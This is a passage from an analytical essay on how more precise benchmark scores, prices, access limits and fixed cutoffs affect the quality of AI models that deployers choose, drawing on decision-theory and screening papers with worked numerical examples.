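Almost all of the fall in quality comes from introducing a benchmark of 100 questions. Quality is lowest when k is one third, which happens between 100 and 500 questions, and it is the same at 500 questions as at 100. Beyond 500, more precise scores raise quality. But perfectly precise scores still leave it 0.9 points below what the retailer would get by buying the most expensive model without looking at scores. Cost explains 74% of the variance in quality, which is above the 62.5% threshold for this λ.

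Real deployers usually start with some information, so the later rows are probably more relevant to someone improving an existing benchmark. In this example, a test maker who lengthened a 100-question benchmark would lower the quality of the retailer's choice only slightly, if at all.

### Who falls in the range?

The range from β/2 to β is easier to interpret in money. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) rate models by their running cost plus the cost of their mistakes. They charge each mistake at a "price of error", the amount the deployer would pay to avoid it. If each mistake costs p dollars, reducing mistakes by one percentage point is worth p cents per request, so λ = 1/p when quality is in percentage points and cost is in cents. The retailer's λ of 2 means an unresolved question costs it 50 cents.

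The break-even price of error is 1/β. At that price, the extra quality of expensive models is worth exactly what it costs. More precision can lower quality only if the deployer's price of error is between one and two times the break-even price. For the retailer, that range is 40 to 80 cents.

For many deployers, a mistake will cost well above this range. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error probably costs over $100 in medical note-taking and perhaps $1 in an online shop's search engine. They compared six models on difficult mathematics questions and found that the models trained to reason at length before answering were worth their extra running cost once a mistake cost one cent. If that comparison were typical of a whole shortlist, the risky range would be one to two cents per mistake. They conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful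 model, because errors cost far more than running it.

The break-even price of error could be higher for two reasons. It rose to $10 when Zellinger and Thomson charged $10 for each minute of waiting, which would put the range at $10 to $20. β also depends on which models are on the shortlist. Among the leading models, an extra cent may buy much less quality than it does across the whole market, so the break-even price for choosing among them may be much higher.

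The model's weakest assumption is that quality rises in a straight line with cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) reports that a single provider's most expensive model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its cheapest, while quality differs much less on most requests. If quality flattens out as cost rises, a deployer with no score may prefer a mid-priced model, and a score can then lead it to choose a more expensive model as well as a cheaper one. If the costs on offer are spread evenly around its original choice and its payoff falls off equally on both sides, expected cost does not change, so by the identity expected quality rises by the full gain in payoff. A quality reversal requires a deployer that would have spent more without the score than with it.

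### Why two models give a jump and many give a curve

In the two-model example, quality stays at 10 until a passes 0.6 and then drops suddenly, while in the normal model it dips smoothly. Both deployers choose from a finite list, so the difference comes from the kind of evidence they get and from averaging over shortlists.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, define a "confidence set" as the beliefs under which every choice that was best at the start is still best. They prove that information has value only if it can move the chooser's belief outside this set. In the example, the set contains every belief that gives B at most a 60% chance of being good. A test with two possible results moves the deployer's probability that B is good to either a or 1 − a, so the favourable result changes the choice if it raises that probability above 60% and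 has no effect otherwise.

The jump disappears with a different sort of test. Suppose a laboratory finds out B's quality for certain with probability t and otherwise reports nothing. The deployer picks A when it hears nothing, so the average quality of the model it picks is 10 − t/2 and its payoff is 7 + t. As t increases from 0 to 1, quality falls steadily from 10 to 9.5 and never reaches 8.5. Both kinds of test range from no information to perfect information, but the laboratory's test never leads the deployer to choose B when B is bad.

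Whitmeyer (2024) makes a general version of this point about payoffs in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. Earlier work by Radner and Stiglitz had shown that a small amount of information can be worthless. Whitmeyer proves that, under a natural measure of the amount of information, the first small amount has positive value if it comes in the form most useful to the chooser, but is almost always worthless if it comes in the least useful form.

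When scores are normally distributed, the threshold is less sharp, because an extreme score is always possible. For example, two models on the retailer's shortlist differ in cost by 2 cents. With no score, the more expensive one leads by 5 points in expected quality and by 1 point in expected payoff. When k is 0.005, the score changes the retailer's choice about once in 2,300 cases. When k is 0.22, it changes the choice 31% of the time, and expected quality is 0.84 points lower than with no score. With a perfect score, the choice changes 41% of the time and the loss shrinks to 0.39 points. As precision increases, expected quality barely changes at first, then falls quickly and partly recovers, much as it does with the two-result test.

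Averaging over shortlists smooths the curve further and creates the lower limit of β/2. For any positive λ, if two models have different prices and the retailer would buy the expensive one without a score, a small enough increase in precision from zero lowers expected quality. But on shortlists where the models have almost the same price, precision raises quality and barely changes spending. When λ is below β/2, the gains on those shortlists outweigh the losses on the others.

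So the limits from the normal model describe an average, and a particular deployer can fall outside them. In the original two-model example, expected quality rises by 3.5 for an extra cost of 3, a slope of about 1.17. If λ were 0.5, less than half that slope, quality would still fall from 10 to 9.25 when a passed 0.9.

### Fixed budgets

Some deployers have a fixed amount to spend and gain nothing from spending less. If the retailer can pay up to 6 cents per conversation, the posted prices determine which models it can afford before it sees any scores. It then picks the affordable model with the highest expected quality. Because its payoff is quality and its options don't depend on the score, Blackwell's theorem implies that a more informative score cannot lower expected quality. Such a score may lead the retailer to a cheaper model, but only because it expects that model to be better.

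The same is true if the budget limits average spending over many choices, because a deployer with a more precise score can still follow its old plan at the same average quality and cost.

This is consistent with the earlier results because a spending limit and a price on spending are equivalent only for a fixed set of options and evidence. Economists often treat the two as equivalent, and Zellinger and Thomson assume a version of this for AI models, in which each set of prices on errors and delay corresponds to a set of limits on them, and vice versa. As scores become more precise, a deployer that keeps spending its whole budget behaves as if λ were falling. In the normal model, a deployer whose average cost must stay the same puts the entire benefit of precision into residual quality. The reversal occurs when λ stays fixed and the deployer can keep what it saves.

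*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) studies a closely parallel problem outside AI. It compares an evaluator who selects a fixed share of candidates with one who accepts everyone whose measured value exceeds a fixed threshold. The same mathematics applies to a company deciding which departments should get an expensive model. If the budget covers 30 departments out of 100, measuring each department's benefit with less noise cannot lower the average benefit of those chosen, but it can if the company instead gives the model to every department whose measured benefit exceeds the price.

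In the second case, the same identity holds with surplus in place of payoff, so the total benefit equals the net surplus plus the price times the share of departments that buy. Less noise never reduces the surplus, but it can change which departments buy and how many. When benefits and errors are normal and independent, eliminating a small amount of noise lowers the average benefit if perfect measurement would lead more than about 80% of departments to buy. The added buyers are mostly departments whose benefit barely exceeds the price, so they raise the total surplus slightly but lower the average benefit.

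The deployers in the examples above discount a noisy score, whereas Lu and Smits assume that the evaluator takes each measurement at face value. Therefore, neither their result nor the protection that a fixed share provides depends on the chooser using Bayes' rule.

### Minimum quality

Other deployers set a minimum quality and buy the cheapest model that reaches it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model selection* recommends that customers first aim for an accuracy target, then try to maintain it with the cheapest and fastest model possible.

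More precision can lower quality under this rule, because the deployer gains nothing from exceeding the minimum. Suppose the deployer in the two-model example requires an expected quality of at least 8. With no test, only A qualifies. Once a reaches 0.8, a favourable result raises B's expected quality to 8, and the deployer switches to B, which is free. Average quality drops from 10 to 9, then rises to 9.5 as the test becomes perfect.

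As long as some model always qualifies, average quality cannot fall below 8, because the deployer picks a model with an expected quality of at least 8 whatever the test shows. Individual choices can still be mistaken. When a is 0.8, one in five favourable results is wrong, and in those cases the deployer ends up with a model whose quality is 4.

If the minimum quality applies to the average over all requests, a deployer may use every improvement in information to save money. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which a cheap model answers 90% of requests correctly, a leading model answers 99%, and the deployer requires 98%. A router that cannot tell easy requests from hard ones has to send at least 88.9% of all requests to the leading model. If the leading model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, this saves only about 11% compared with sending it every request.

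Now suppose the router can identify exactly which requests the cheap model would get wrong, and the leading model gets right everything that the cheap one does. The leading model corrects nine out of ten of the cheap model's mistakes, so the router still reaches 98% accuracy when it sends the leading model just 8.9% of requests. This costs about an eighth as much as using the leading model alone, but a deployer that switches from the leading model to the router loses a percentage point of accuracy.

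An average can also hide where that point was lost. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but fails on every question about one kind of medication interaction. It would meet a 99% minimum but be useless to the people who ask those questions. They propose a separate minimum for each group of requests, which would limit the loss for each group but also reduce the savings.

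### Hidden costs

So far, the deployer has known what every model costs. If it can see only the scores, a high score is also a clue that a model is expensive. Suppose cost rises with quality by an average of b per unit, and a score reveals nothing more about cost once quality is known. Apart from a constant that is the same for every model, the expected payoff is then

(1 − λb) × expected quality.

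If λb is below 1, the deployer picks the model with the highest score, and more precision raises quality. If λb is above 1, each extra unit of quality adds more weighted cost than it is worth, so the deployer picks the model with the lowest score. More precision then lowers quality, because the model with the lowest score is more reliably a low-quality one.

In the normal model, let σq be the standard deviation of quality and K the share of the variance in scores that reflects quality. When λb is above 1, the chosen model's expected quality is e_n σq√K below average. This gap always widens as scores become more precise, while the payoff also rises.

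With the retailer's figures, b is about 0.29 cents per point, so λb is about 0.59 and the retailer would still choose the top score. For a thriftier retailer with λ = 4, perfect scores raise expected quality if prices are posted and lower it if they are hidden. If prices are posted and it has no scores, this retailer buys the cheapest of the ten models, at an expected quality 7.7 points below average. Perfect scores reduce the shortfall to 2.2 points. If prices are hidden and it has no scores, it chooses at random, so its expected quality is average. With perfect scores, its expected quality falls to 9.0 points below average.

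Costs are rarely hidden completely, since developers publish their prices. But those prices are per token, and a deployer's bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that sending 2% of requests to a model that charges 25 times as much per token as the model handling the rest should cut costs by a factor of 16.9, compared with using the expensive model for everything. If those 2% use 100 times as many tokens per request as the others, the factor falls to 1.46.

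Token use can therefore partly bring back the hidden-cost problem even when prices are posted. A model might score better than its price predicts because it writes much longer reasoning before it answers. If each point of residual quality brings b cents of extra token costs, the retailer should value that point at 1 − λb instead of 1. When λb is above 1, a surprisingly good score counts against a model, and for a retailer with λ below β, more precision lowers expected quality throughout. The retailer can avoid this by running each model on a sample of its own conversations and checking the bill.

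## When better models are harder to get, what does a more accurate ranking do?

A deployer may hesitate to choose a strong model because it has a waiting list, strict usage limits or slow responses. These obstacles can produce a quality reversal for much the same reason that prices can, although a deployer has more ways around them. The closest formal treatment, *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025), studies an employer hiring from a ranked list on which the best candidates are the least likely to be available.

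### An employer with a ranked list

The employer can invite only one candidate to a lengthy final interview and cannot replace them if they decline the job. It doesn't know each candidate's true value, but it has a ranking, made by adding random noise to the true values and sorting the results. Less noise makes the ranking more accurate. The employer also sees whether each candidate is free or busy (for instance, already employed). Better candidates are more often busy. A busy candidate with value v is worth only v/γ to the employer, where γ is at least 1, because they are less likely to accept an offer.

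Busyness is therefore both a drawback and a sign of quality, just as a high price was for the deployer in the previous section. Donahue and colleagues compare it to a crowd in a restaurant, which suggests good food but means a longer wait.

Most of their results concern a "superstar" setting. One candidate has a high value v₁ and is free with probability p₁. All the others have a lower value v₂ and are free with a higher probability p₂. The strength of busyness as a clue is

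r = [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)].

If the superstar is free 10% of the time and the others 40% of the time, then r = 6. This means that if the ranking could not separate a busy candidate from a free one, the busy one would be six times as likely to be the superstar. A second ratio also takes account of the penalty:

R = r × (v₁/γ − v₂)/(v₁ − v₂/γ).

When the other candidates are worth nothing, R is r/γ. The employer favours busy candidates if R is above 1 and free ones otherwise.

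Among candidates with the same status, the employer should always prefer the highest-ranked one, so it only has to compare the first free candidate on the list with the first busy one. Under a "first-busy" strategy, it takes the highest-ranked busy candidate within a window at the top of the list. If everyone in the window is free, it takes the top-ranked candidate. A "first-free" strategy works the same way with "free" and "busy" swapped.

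The window depends on P_j, the chance that the superstar is in position j. It extends down to the last position where P₁/P_j is at most R for a first-busy employer, or at most 1/R for a first-free employer. A more accurate ranking raises P₁/P_j for lower positions, so the window stays the same or shrinks. If only the top position is left, the employer ignores busyness and follows the ranking.

These strategies are optimal when the other candidates are worth nothing, and usually close to optimal otherwise. Donahue and colleagues construct an exception with three candidates and an uninformative ranking, in which whether to pick a free or a busy candidate depends on how many are busy. Suppose v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0.3, γ = 2 and r = 6. If one candidate is busy, the employer should pick that candidate, because a lone busy candidate is much more likely to be the superstar than either of two busy candidates.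 If two are busy, the employer should pick the free one.

### What more accuracy changes

A more accurate ranking always raises the expected payoff of an employer that uses one of these strategies. The proof resembles the coin-toss argument for Blackwell's theorem, since an employer with a more accurate ranking could swap positions at random until its list was as unreliable as a less accurate one. The undesirable effects that Donahue and colleagues describe fall on parties other than the employer, such as unemployed candidates passed over for people who already have jobs, or the company that supplies the ranking.

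Their next theorem is about how often the employer picks a busy candidate. More accuracy raises this chance under first-free and may lower it under first-busy. A first-free employer picks a busy candidate only when everyone in its window of k positions is busy, which has probability

(1 − p₂)^(k−1) × [1 − p₂ + C(p₂ − p₁)],

where C is the chance that the superstar is in the window. More accuracy raises C, and a smaller window gives the employer fewer chances to find someone free, so both effects push the probability up. For a first-busy employer, the effects conflict. With a fixed window, more accuracy makes it likelier that somebody in the window is busy, but when the window shrinks, the employer has fewer places to look for a busy candidate.

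A more accurate ranking can also raise or lower the chance that an employer picks the top-ranked candidate. A first-free employer skips the top candidate if that candidate is busy, and a more accurate ranking usually makes the top candidate more likely to be busy. A company that judged its ranking by how often customers clicked the first result could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

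Both results extend to candidates with many different values, as long as the employer's window never grows as accuracy increases. With standard kinds of noise, the best choice is still either the first free or the first busy candidate.

### Two candidates

None of these theorems establishes whether the employer picks better candidates, so the example below applies the model to two candidates. One is worth 1 and is available with probability 0.1, and the other is worth 0 and is available with probability 0.4. These probabilities come from one of the paper's simulations, and γ = 2. Accuracy is the chance that the ranking puts the better candidate first.

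Here R = 6/2 = 3. The employer prefers a busy candidate in second place to a free one in first place as long as accuracy divided by inaccuracy is at most 3, or accuracy is at most 0.75. Above 0.75, the employer always follows the ranking.

| Accuracy of the ranking | Chance of picking the better candidate | Chance of picking a busy candidate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 65% | 96% | 0.335 |
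| Just below 0.75 | 79.5% | 96% | 0.4125 |
| Just above 0.75 | 75% | 82.5% | 0.4125 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 87% | 0.495 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 90% | 0.55 |

The chance of picking the better candidate drops by 4.5 percentage points at the threshold and doesn't recover until accuracy reaches 0.795. The payoff is the same on both sides of the threshold and rises everywhere else.

The change of strategy matters only when the first-ranked candidate is free and the other is busy, which happens 13.5% of the time at the threshold. In those cases, the ranking implies odds of 3 to 1 that the free candidate is better, while the other candidate's being busy implies odds of 6 to 1 the other way. Combined, the odds are 2 to 1 that the busy candidate is better. But a busy candidate is worth half as much to the employer, so the employer is indifferent between the two. If the ranking is slightly more accurate,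 the employer prefers the free candidate.

The employer thus starts relying on the ranking instead of busyness while busyness is still the better clue to quality. An employer that cared only about quality would keep relying on busyness until the ranking's accuracy reached 6/7 (about 0.86), and its chance of picking the better candidate would never fall as accuracy rose.

The size of the drop depends on the penalty. When the worse candidate is worth nothing and γ is between 1 and r, the drop is

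p₂(1 − p₁)(γ − 1)/(γ + r).

If γ is 4, the employer starts following the ranking once its accuracy reaches 0.6, and the chance of picking the better candidate falls from 70.8% to 60%. As γ approaches 6, the threshold approaches 0.5 and the drop approaches 15 percentage points. As in the cost model with λ just below β, the loss is greatest when the chooser is almost indifferent to begin with.

Above 6, the employer prefers free candidates and the reversal disappears. With γ = 15, the employer picks the first-ranked candidate less often as accuracy improves, from 79% of the time with no information to 73% at an accuracy of about 0.71. Past that threshold, it follows the ranking, and its chance of picking the better candidate jumps from 47% to 71%. Its chance of picking a busy candidate also rises, from 54% below the threshold to 81% just above it.

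The pattern is the same for longer lists if every candidate except the superstar is worth nothing. More accuracy lowers the chance of picking the superstar where a first-busy employer's window shrinks, and raises it everywhere else. A quality reversal therefore happens only if busyness is a strong enough clue to outweigh the penalty, which may be uncommon. Donahue and colleagues cite a field experiment by Filippas, Horton and Urraca in which job candidates could pay to signal that they were available. Most employers seemed to choose the first free candidate.

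The calculation also counts whom the employer picks, whether or not that person accepts. If 1/γ is the chance that a busy candidate accepts an offer, the average payoff in the table equals the chance of hiring the better candidate, and it never falls. The reversal matters in practice only if the busy candidate does the job at full quality but is worth less to the employer for another reason, such as a delay.

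### Where busyness comes from

The theorems take each candidate's chance of being free as given. In a simulation by Donahue and colleagues, those chances depend on earlier employers' choices. Employers arrive one at a time, each with a new ranking of ten candidates, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is free. At each step, every busy candidate has a 40% chance of becoming free again. One candidate is worth 5 and the rest are worth nothing.

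On average, the best candidate was free about 37% of the time and each of the others about 80% of the time. Busyness became a strong clue (r was about 6.5), even though each employer avoided only people who were already taken. The best strategy for another employer entering this market depended on its penalty.

| Penalty (γ) | R | Best strategy in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.3 | First-busy, looking at the top three |
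| 4 | 1.6 | Follow the ranking |
| 15 | 0.43 | First-free, looking at the top two |

The formula for the window matches the direction of each preference but only approximates its extent. For γ = 1.5, it predicts that the employer should look at the top four. The middle case is close, because R is about 1.6 and the best candidate was about 1.5 times as likely to be ranked first as second.

If the other employers instead pick the first busy candidate among the top three, the best candidate is free only about 25% of the time and the others about 90% of the time. These rounded figures give an r of about 27. For an employer with γ = 1.5, the best strategy is still to pick the first busy candidate, but from about the top five. Donahue and colleagues see this as a motive for herding, since each employer that picks busy candidates gives the next one more reason to do the same.

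A similar feedback effect could weaken the two-candidate reversal. If every employer's ranking became more accurate, the best candidate would probably be busy more often. Busyness would then be a stronger clue to which candidate is best, and employers would need an even more accurate ranking before they stopped relying on busyness.

### Many choosers with one ranking

When many employers use the same ranking, they also compete for the same applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that all see the same score for each applicant, which is the chance that the applicant would pass an interview. Each firm can interview a limited share of applicants, and an applicant with several offers accepts one at random.

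Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both interview the top 20% and always reach the same verdicts, together they hire 18% of all applicants. If they divide the top 40% between them, they hire 32%. This division is also an equilibrium, meaning neither firm could do better by changing its own plan. When N firms can each interview only a very small share of applicants, avoiding one another multiplies total hires by almost N. In every case Baek and colleagues tested, a central planner could have improved on the equilibrium by less than 15%.

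To reach that equilibrium, a firm needs to know how many competitors are pursuing each applicant, and it can learn little about this from its own records. If one group of applicants yields a hire 10% of the time and another 15%, the firm would have to interview 254 people from each group to identify the better one with 95% reliability. Baek and colleagues therefore recommend that hiring platforms publish how much competition there is for each applicant. They treat hiring as a single round, so a firm that loses an applicant can't go back for another, which probably overstates the damage from crowding.

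Baek and colleagues do not vary the accuracy of the score. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Kleinberg and Raghavan, compares an accurate shared ranking with less accurate private ones. Firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The shared ranking can be the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, even though the firms would hire better people on average if they all used private rankings. When the first two firms both use the shared ranking, the second gets the candidate ranked second, whereas a private ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

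*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the total value of the people hired in equilibrium is at least half of what the best combination of rankings would achieve, as long as each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Some of the people a firm would hire under the best combination may already have been hired by the time its turn comes in equilibrium. If those people account for at least half of the best combination's value, the equilibrium hires are worth at least that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and they could capture it by changing rankings. No firm gains by changing rankings in equilibrium, so the firms' hires must already be worth at least that much.

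In both of these models, hiring someone removes them from the list. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2025) shows that the benefit of a ranking depends heavily on this. If any number of people can choose the same item, a more accurate public ranking raises the average quality they get. If each item can serve only one person and there are as many items as people, the ranking changes who gets the best items but not the average quality, because every item goes to someone.

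The second result also holds for items that can serve many people, as long as there are exactly as many places as people. Suppose 100 retailers are choosing between model A, which resolves 90% of customer questions, and model B, which resolves 80%. If A can serve 60 retailers and B can serve 40, the average resolution rate is 86% with or without a ranking. If B could serve all 100, retailers with no ranking might split evenly, for an average of 85%, and a perfect ranking would raise it to 86% by filling A's remaining places. If A could also serve all 100, a perfect ranking would raise the average to 90%.

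Besbes and colleagues find that information about individual fit, by contrast, raises average payoffs even when every place is taken, because people choose items that suit them instead of competing for the same ones. A separate score for each kind of task could therefore help retailers with different needs when a more accurate overall ranking would not.

### From candidates to models

AI models can be hard to get because developers limit how many requests a customer can send and restrict some models to approved organisations. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) describes a launch in which enterprise and security partners got access before most paying ChatGPT subscribers.

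But unlike a job candidate, a model can serve many customers at once, and crowding usually slows it down before it shuts anyone out. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) models customers who share a language model's limited computing power, so responses get slower as total demand rises. In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025), users divide their requests among several providers according to price, response time and congestion.

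With this kind of crowding, a more accurate shared ranking can leave every deployer worse off. Suppose two models have qualities of 100 and 80, and deployers do not know which is which. A model used by a share x of deployers can handle a fraction 1 − x/2 of their requests, and the payoff is quality times that fraction. With no ranking, half the deployers use each model and the average payoff is 67.5. With a perfect ranking, deployers move to the better model until both models give the same payoff. Two thirds of deployers then use the better model, and everyone's payoff is 66.7. If a planner sent 56% of deployers to the better model, the average would be 67.8.

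In this example, the average quality of the chosen model rises from 90 to 93.3 while payoffs fall, which is the opposite of a quality reversal. This result is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns a single deployer whose options stay the same. If only one small deployer had the better ranking, crowding would not change, and that deployer's expected payoff could not fall.

A deployer can also try another model when its first choice is unavailable. Suppose the candidates in the two-candidate example are models, a busy model is available to a new customer half the time, and the deployer can try the other model without penalty if the first is unavailable. It should then start with the model more likely to be better. At an accuracy of 0.75, it gets the better model about 48% of the time, compared with 41% if it has only one attempt. Because its payoff is only the quality of the model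 it gets, a more accurate ranking cannot lower that quality on average.

The same is true of usage limits if the deployer can send requests to another model when the first is too busy. The deployer's payoff is then the average quality over all its requests. A quality reversal can occur only if the deployer faces some loss that it cannot avoid by rerouting requests. For example, a retailer that can afford to test and connect only one model may prefer a weaker one to a better one that keeps customers waiting.

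The retailer must also regard restricted access as a sign that a model would be good at the retailer's task. That is reasonable if a waiting list exists because similar retailers tried the model and liked it. But if the developer restricts a model because of its abilities in biology, the restriction is weak evidence of how well the model answers refund questions. In that case r is close to 1, so the retailer leans towards models it can get easily. A more accurate ranking then always makes the retailer more likely to pick the better candidate in the two-candidate model.

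A model that is easy to get may be one that other organisations have tested and rejected. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, studies a seller who approaches buyers one at a time, where no buyer knows how many have already refused. Extra information raises the total gains from trade if it leads buyers to reject deals they would have accepted, but generally lowers them if it leads buyers to accept deals they would have rejected. This is because a buyer who sees a good sign doesn't know whether earlier buyers saw bad ones. A retailer considering a little-used model may have the same problem, although the developer can sell the model to many customers, whereas Akkar's seller has only one item. If other organisations published their test results, the retailer could more easily tell whether they had rejected the model or overlooked it.

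## What changes when deployers use a fixed cutoff or simply take the top score?

Blackwell's guarantee assumes that the chooser adapts to the signal. A deployer who always buys the top-scoring model, or approves every model above 70%, follows the same rule whether the benchmark has 100 questions or 10,000. More precise scores can then lower the deployer's payoff as well as the quality of the models it chooses.

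### Taking the top score

Suppose quality and scores are jointly normal across models. For each point by which a model's score exceeds the average, its expected quality is Cov(q, s)/Var(s) points higher. The top score among n models exceeds the average by e_n × sd(s), where sd(s) is the standard deviation of the scores. The chosen model's expected quality, measured from the average, is therefore

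e_n × Cov(q, s) / sd(s).

Random error unrelated to quality increases sd(s) but does not change the covariance between score and quality. Removing this error therefore strengthens any relation between the two, whether positive or negative. Expected quality falls only if the error-free score is negatively related to quality.

When the retailer picks the top scorer among ten models on the general benchmark, using more questions leads it to a better model. Its choice is 6.8 points better than average with 100 questions, 7.7 with 500 and 8.0 with unlimited questions. When the retailer weighed scores against prices, its choice was 6.2 points better than average with either 100 or 500 questions, because it took part of the benefit as savings.

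The payoff, however, can fall as scores become more precise. Replacing q with q − λc in the formula gives a covariance of 34 − 10λ with the retailer's figures, which is negative when λ is above 3.4. A thriftier retailer with λ = 4 that always buys the top scorer gets a payoff 1.2 points below average with 100 questions and 1.4 points below with unlimited questions. The theorem still holds, because this retailer could have used the better scores together with the prices.

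More precise scores lower the expected quality of the chosen model only if the benchmark rewards something that goes with poor performance on the deployer's task. Suppose quality q and cost c each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.6, so expensive models tend to be worse at the task. The score is q + 2c + noise, perhaps because the benchmark rewards long reasoning, which makes a model expensive and frustrates customers. The covariance between quality and score is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, and the error-free score has a variance of 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. With a noise variance of 4, the expected quality of the top-scoring model is (−0.2/√6.6)e_n = −0.078e_n. With no noise, it is (−0.2/√2.6)e_n = −0.124e_n. Among ten models, removing the noise moves the expected quality of the pick from 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations below average.

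This case is unusual. If more expensive models are generally better, a score that also rewards cost is positively related to quality, however large the reward. The relationship could turn negative if the score penalised cost heavily, as a ranking by accuracy per dollar might. For that to happen, systematic error has to fall by more than one point, on average, for each extra point of quality. This seems unlikely across the whole market, but more plausible on a shortlist of leading models whose quality barely differs.

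Real scores are often not normally distributed. Smola rejected normality for all 57 subjects of MMLU and for 60 of 114 benchmarks in a merged collection. If expected quality still rises linearly with the score, the formula holds and only the factor e_n changes. A more serious problem arises if the highest scores predict lower quality than moderately high ones.

### Stricter cutoffs and more precise scores

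Some organisations might approve every model whose raw score is above a cutoff and let their teams choose from the list. The deployer in the earlier section instead required a minimum expected quality. Moving the cutoff and using a more precise test can both change the average quality of the approved models, but they have different effects.

Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. A test with about 100 questions adds a random error whose standard deviation is also about 5.

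| Cutoff | Approved, 100 questions | Average quality | Approved, no error | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 60.6 | 98% | 60.3 |
| 60 | 50% | 62.8 | 50% | 64.0 |
| 70 | 8% | 66.6 | 2% | 71.9 |

Raising the cutoff always improves the average here. Removing the error raises the average at cutoffs of 60 and 70 but lowers it slightly at 50. Lu and Smits found the same effect when almost everyone passes. Approving a fixed share of models, rather than using a fixed cutoff, would again avoid this drop.

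### When a higher score is a worse sign

With other kinds of error, raising the cutoff can lower the average quality of what passes. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) gives the example of a journal editor who relies on referees' grades. Of 100 papers, 10 deserve an A−, 40 a B+, 40 a B− and 10 a C+. Referees grade a paper correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise they are equally likely to grade it two levels too high or two levels too low.

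No paper deserves an A, so any A is a grading error. If the editor publishes only papers graded A or above, five get in, of which four are really B+ papers and one is really an A−. If the editor lowers the bar to A−, eight correctly graded A− papers also get in. The share of true A− papers rises from 20% to 69%, so the lower bar gives the journal more papers and raises their average quality.

More precise grading does not cause the same harm in this example. If referees erred 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the editor still published the five highest-graded papers, the share of true A− papers among those five would rise from 20% to 60%.

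Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any bounded range of qualities, some unbiased error makes one cutoff select almost perfectly and a higher one select no better than chance. The error in their proof is usually zero but occasionally large. Once the cutoff exceeds the highest true quality, only candidates with a large positive error pass, and good and bad candidates are equally likely to get one. The problem occurs only at high cutoffs, and cannot occur when the cutoff is below the average quality minus the largest possible error.

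A stricter cutoff cannot lower the average quality of the models that pass if scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property holds if, for any two levels of quality, the probability of a given score at the higher level divided by its probability at the lower level never falls as the score rises. A higher score is then never evidence of lower quality. If the score is quality plus independent error, the property holds for any distribution of quality when the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and uniform errors.

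A higher score can imply lower expected quality even when the error distribution has a single peak. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) gives an example in which the error is most likely to be zero, becomes steadily less likely up to 1, and is then equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a score of 1 implies an expected quality of 0.58. A score of 2 implies only 0.5, the same as no score at all, because it requires an error between 1 and 2, and all errors in that range are equally likely.

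### Noise that improves a selection

The editor example concerns strictness. In later work, Lagziel and Lehrer hold the share of accepted candidates fixed and change the noise. Their *Screening Dominance* (2022) shows that adding a coin toss to the scores can improve the average quality of candidates above the cutoff.

*A Comparison of Noisy Signals in Screening* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a simplified example in which the evaluator accepts the top-scoring half of candidates. True A candidates score A and true B candidates score B, with each group making up 18% of the total. True B+ candidates score A−, and true A− candidates score B+, with each group making up 32%. The evaluator therefore accepts the true As and the true B+s.

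Now the evaluator tosses a coin for each candidate to move the score up or down one level. The accepted half still includes all the As, but true A− candidates have replaced half of the B+ candidates. The coin toss adds no information about any candidate, but it helps because the original scores put two groups in the wrong order and the evaluator relied on that order.

An evaluator who understood the scores would accept those who scored A or B+ and do better still. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that extra independent noise never helps someone who accepts candidates in order of expected quality given their scores. Even under a cutoff, some reductions in error never make the selection worse when the accepted share is fixed. For continuous errors, they prove that one error distribution is at least as good as another for every population and every share exactly when any two of its percentiles are no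 farther apart than the same two percentiles of the other. Halving every error and replacing a normal error with one with smaller variance both meet this condition.

An additional test can also make selection worse if the chooser uses it mechanically. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) gives an example in which a population's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When one test, with an error of up to 0.25 either way, selects the top 5%, the average value of those selected is about 0.925. When the same test selects the top 10% and a second test, with an error of up to 0.2, selects half of those, the average drops to about 0.922.

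The second test is more accurate, but the procedure discards the first score once a candidate passes. A retailer that shortlists models on a public benchmark and then ranks them only on its own small test makes the same mistake. If it combined the two scores correctly, the second test could not lower the expected quality of its choice. Many rounds of lenient cuts also solve the problem. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the outcome approaches perfect selection as the number of rounds grows.

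### Long tails and repeated selection

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, model competing firms. Half have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. Each firm's performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them. In one version of the model, each firm's luck stays the same for life.

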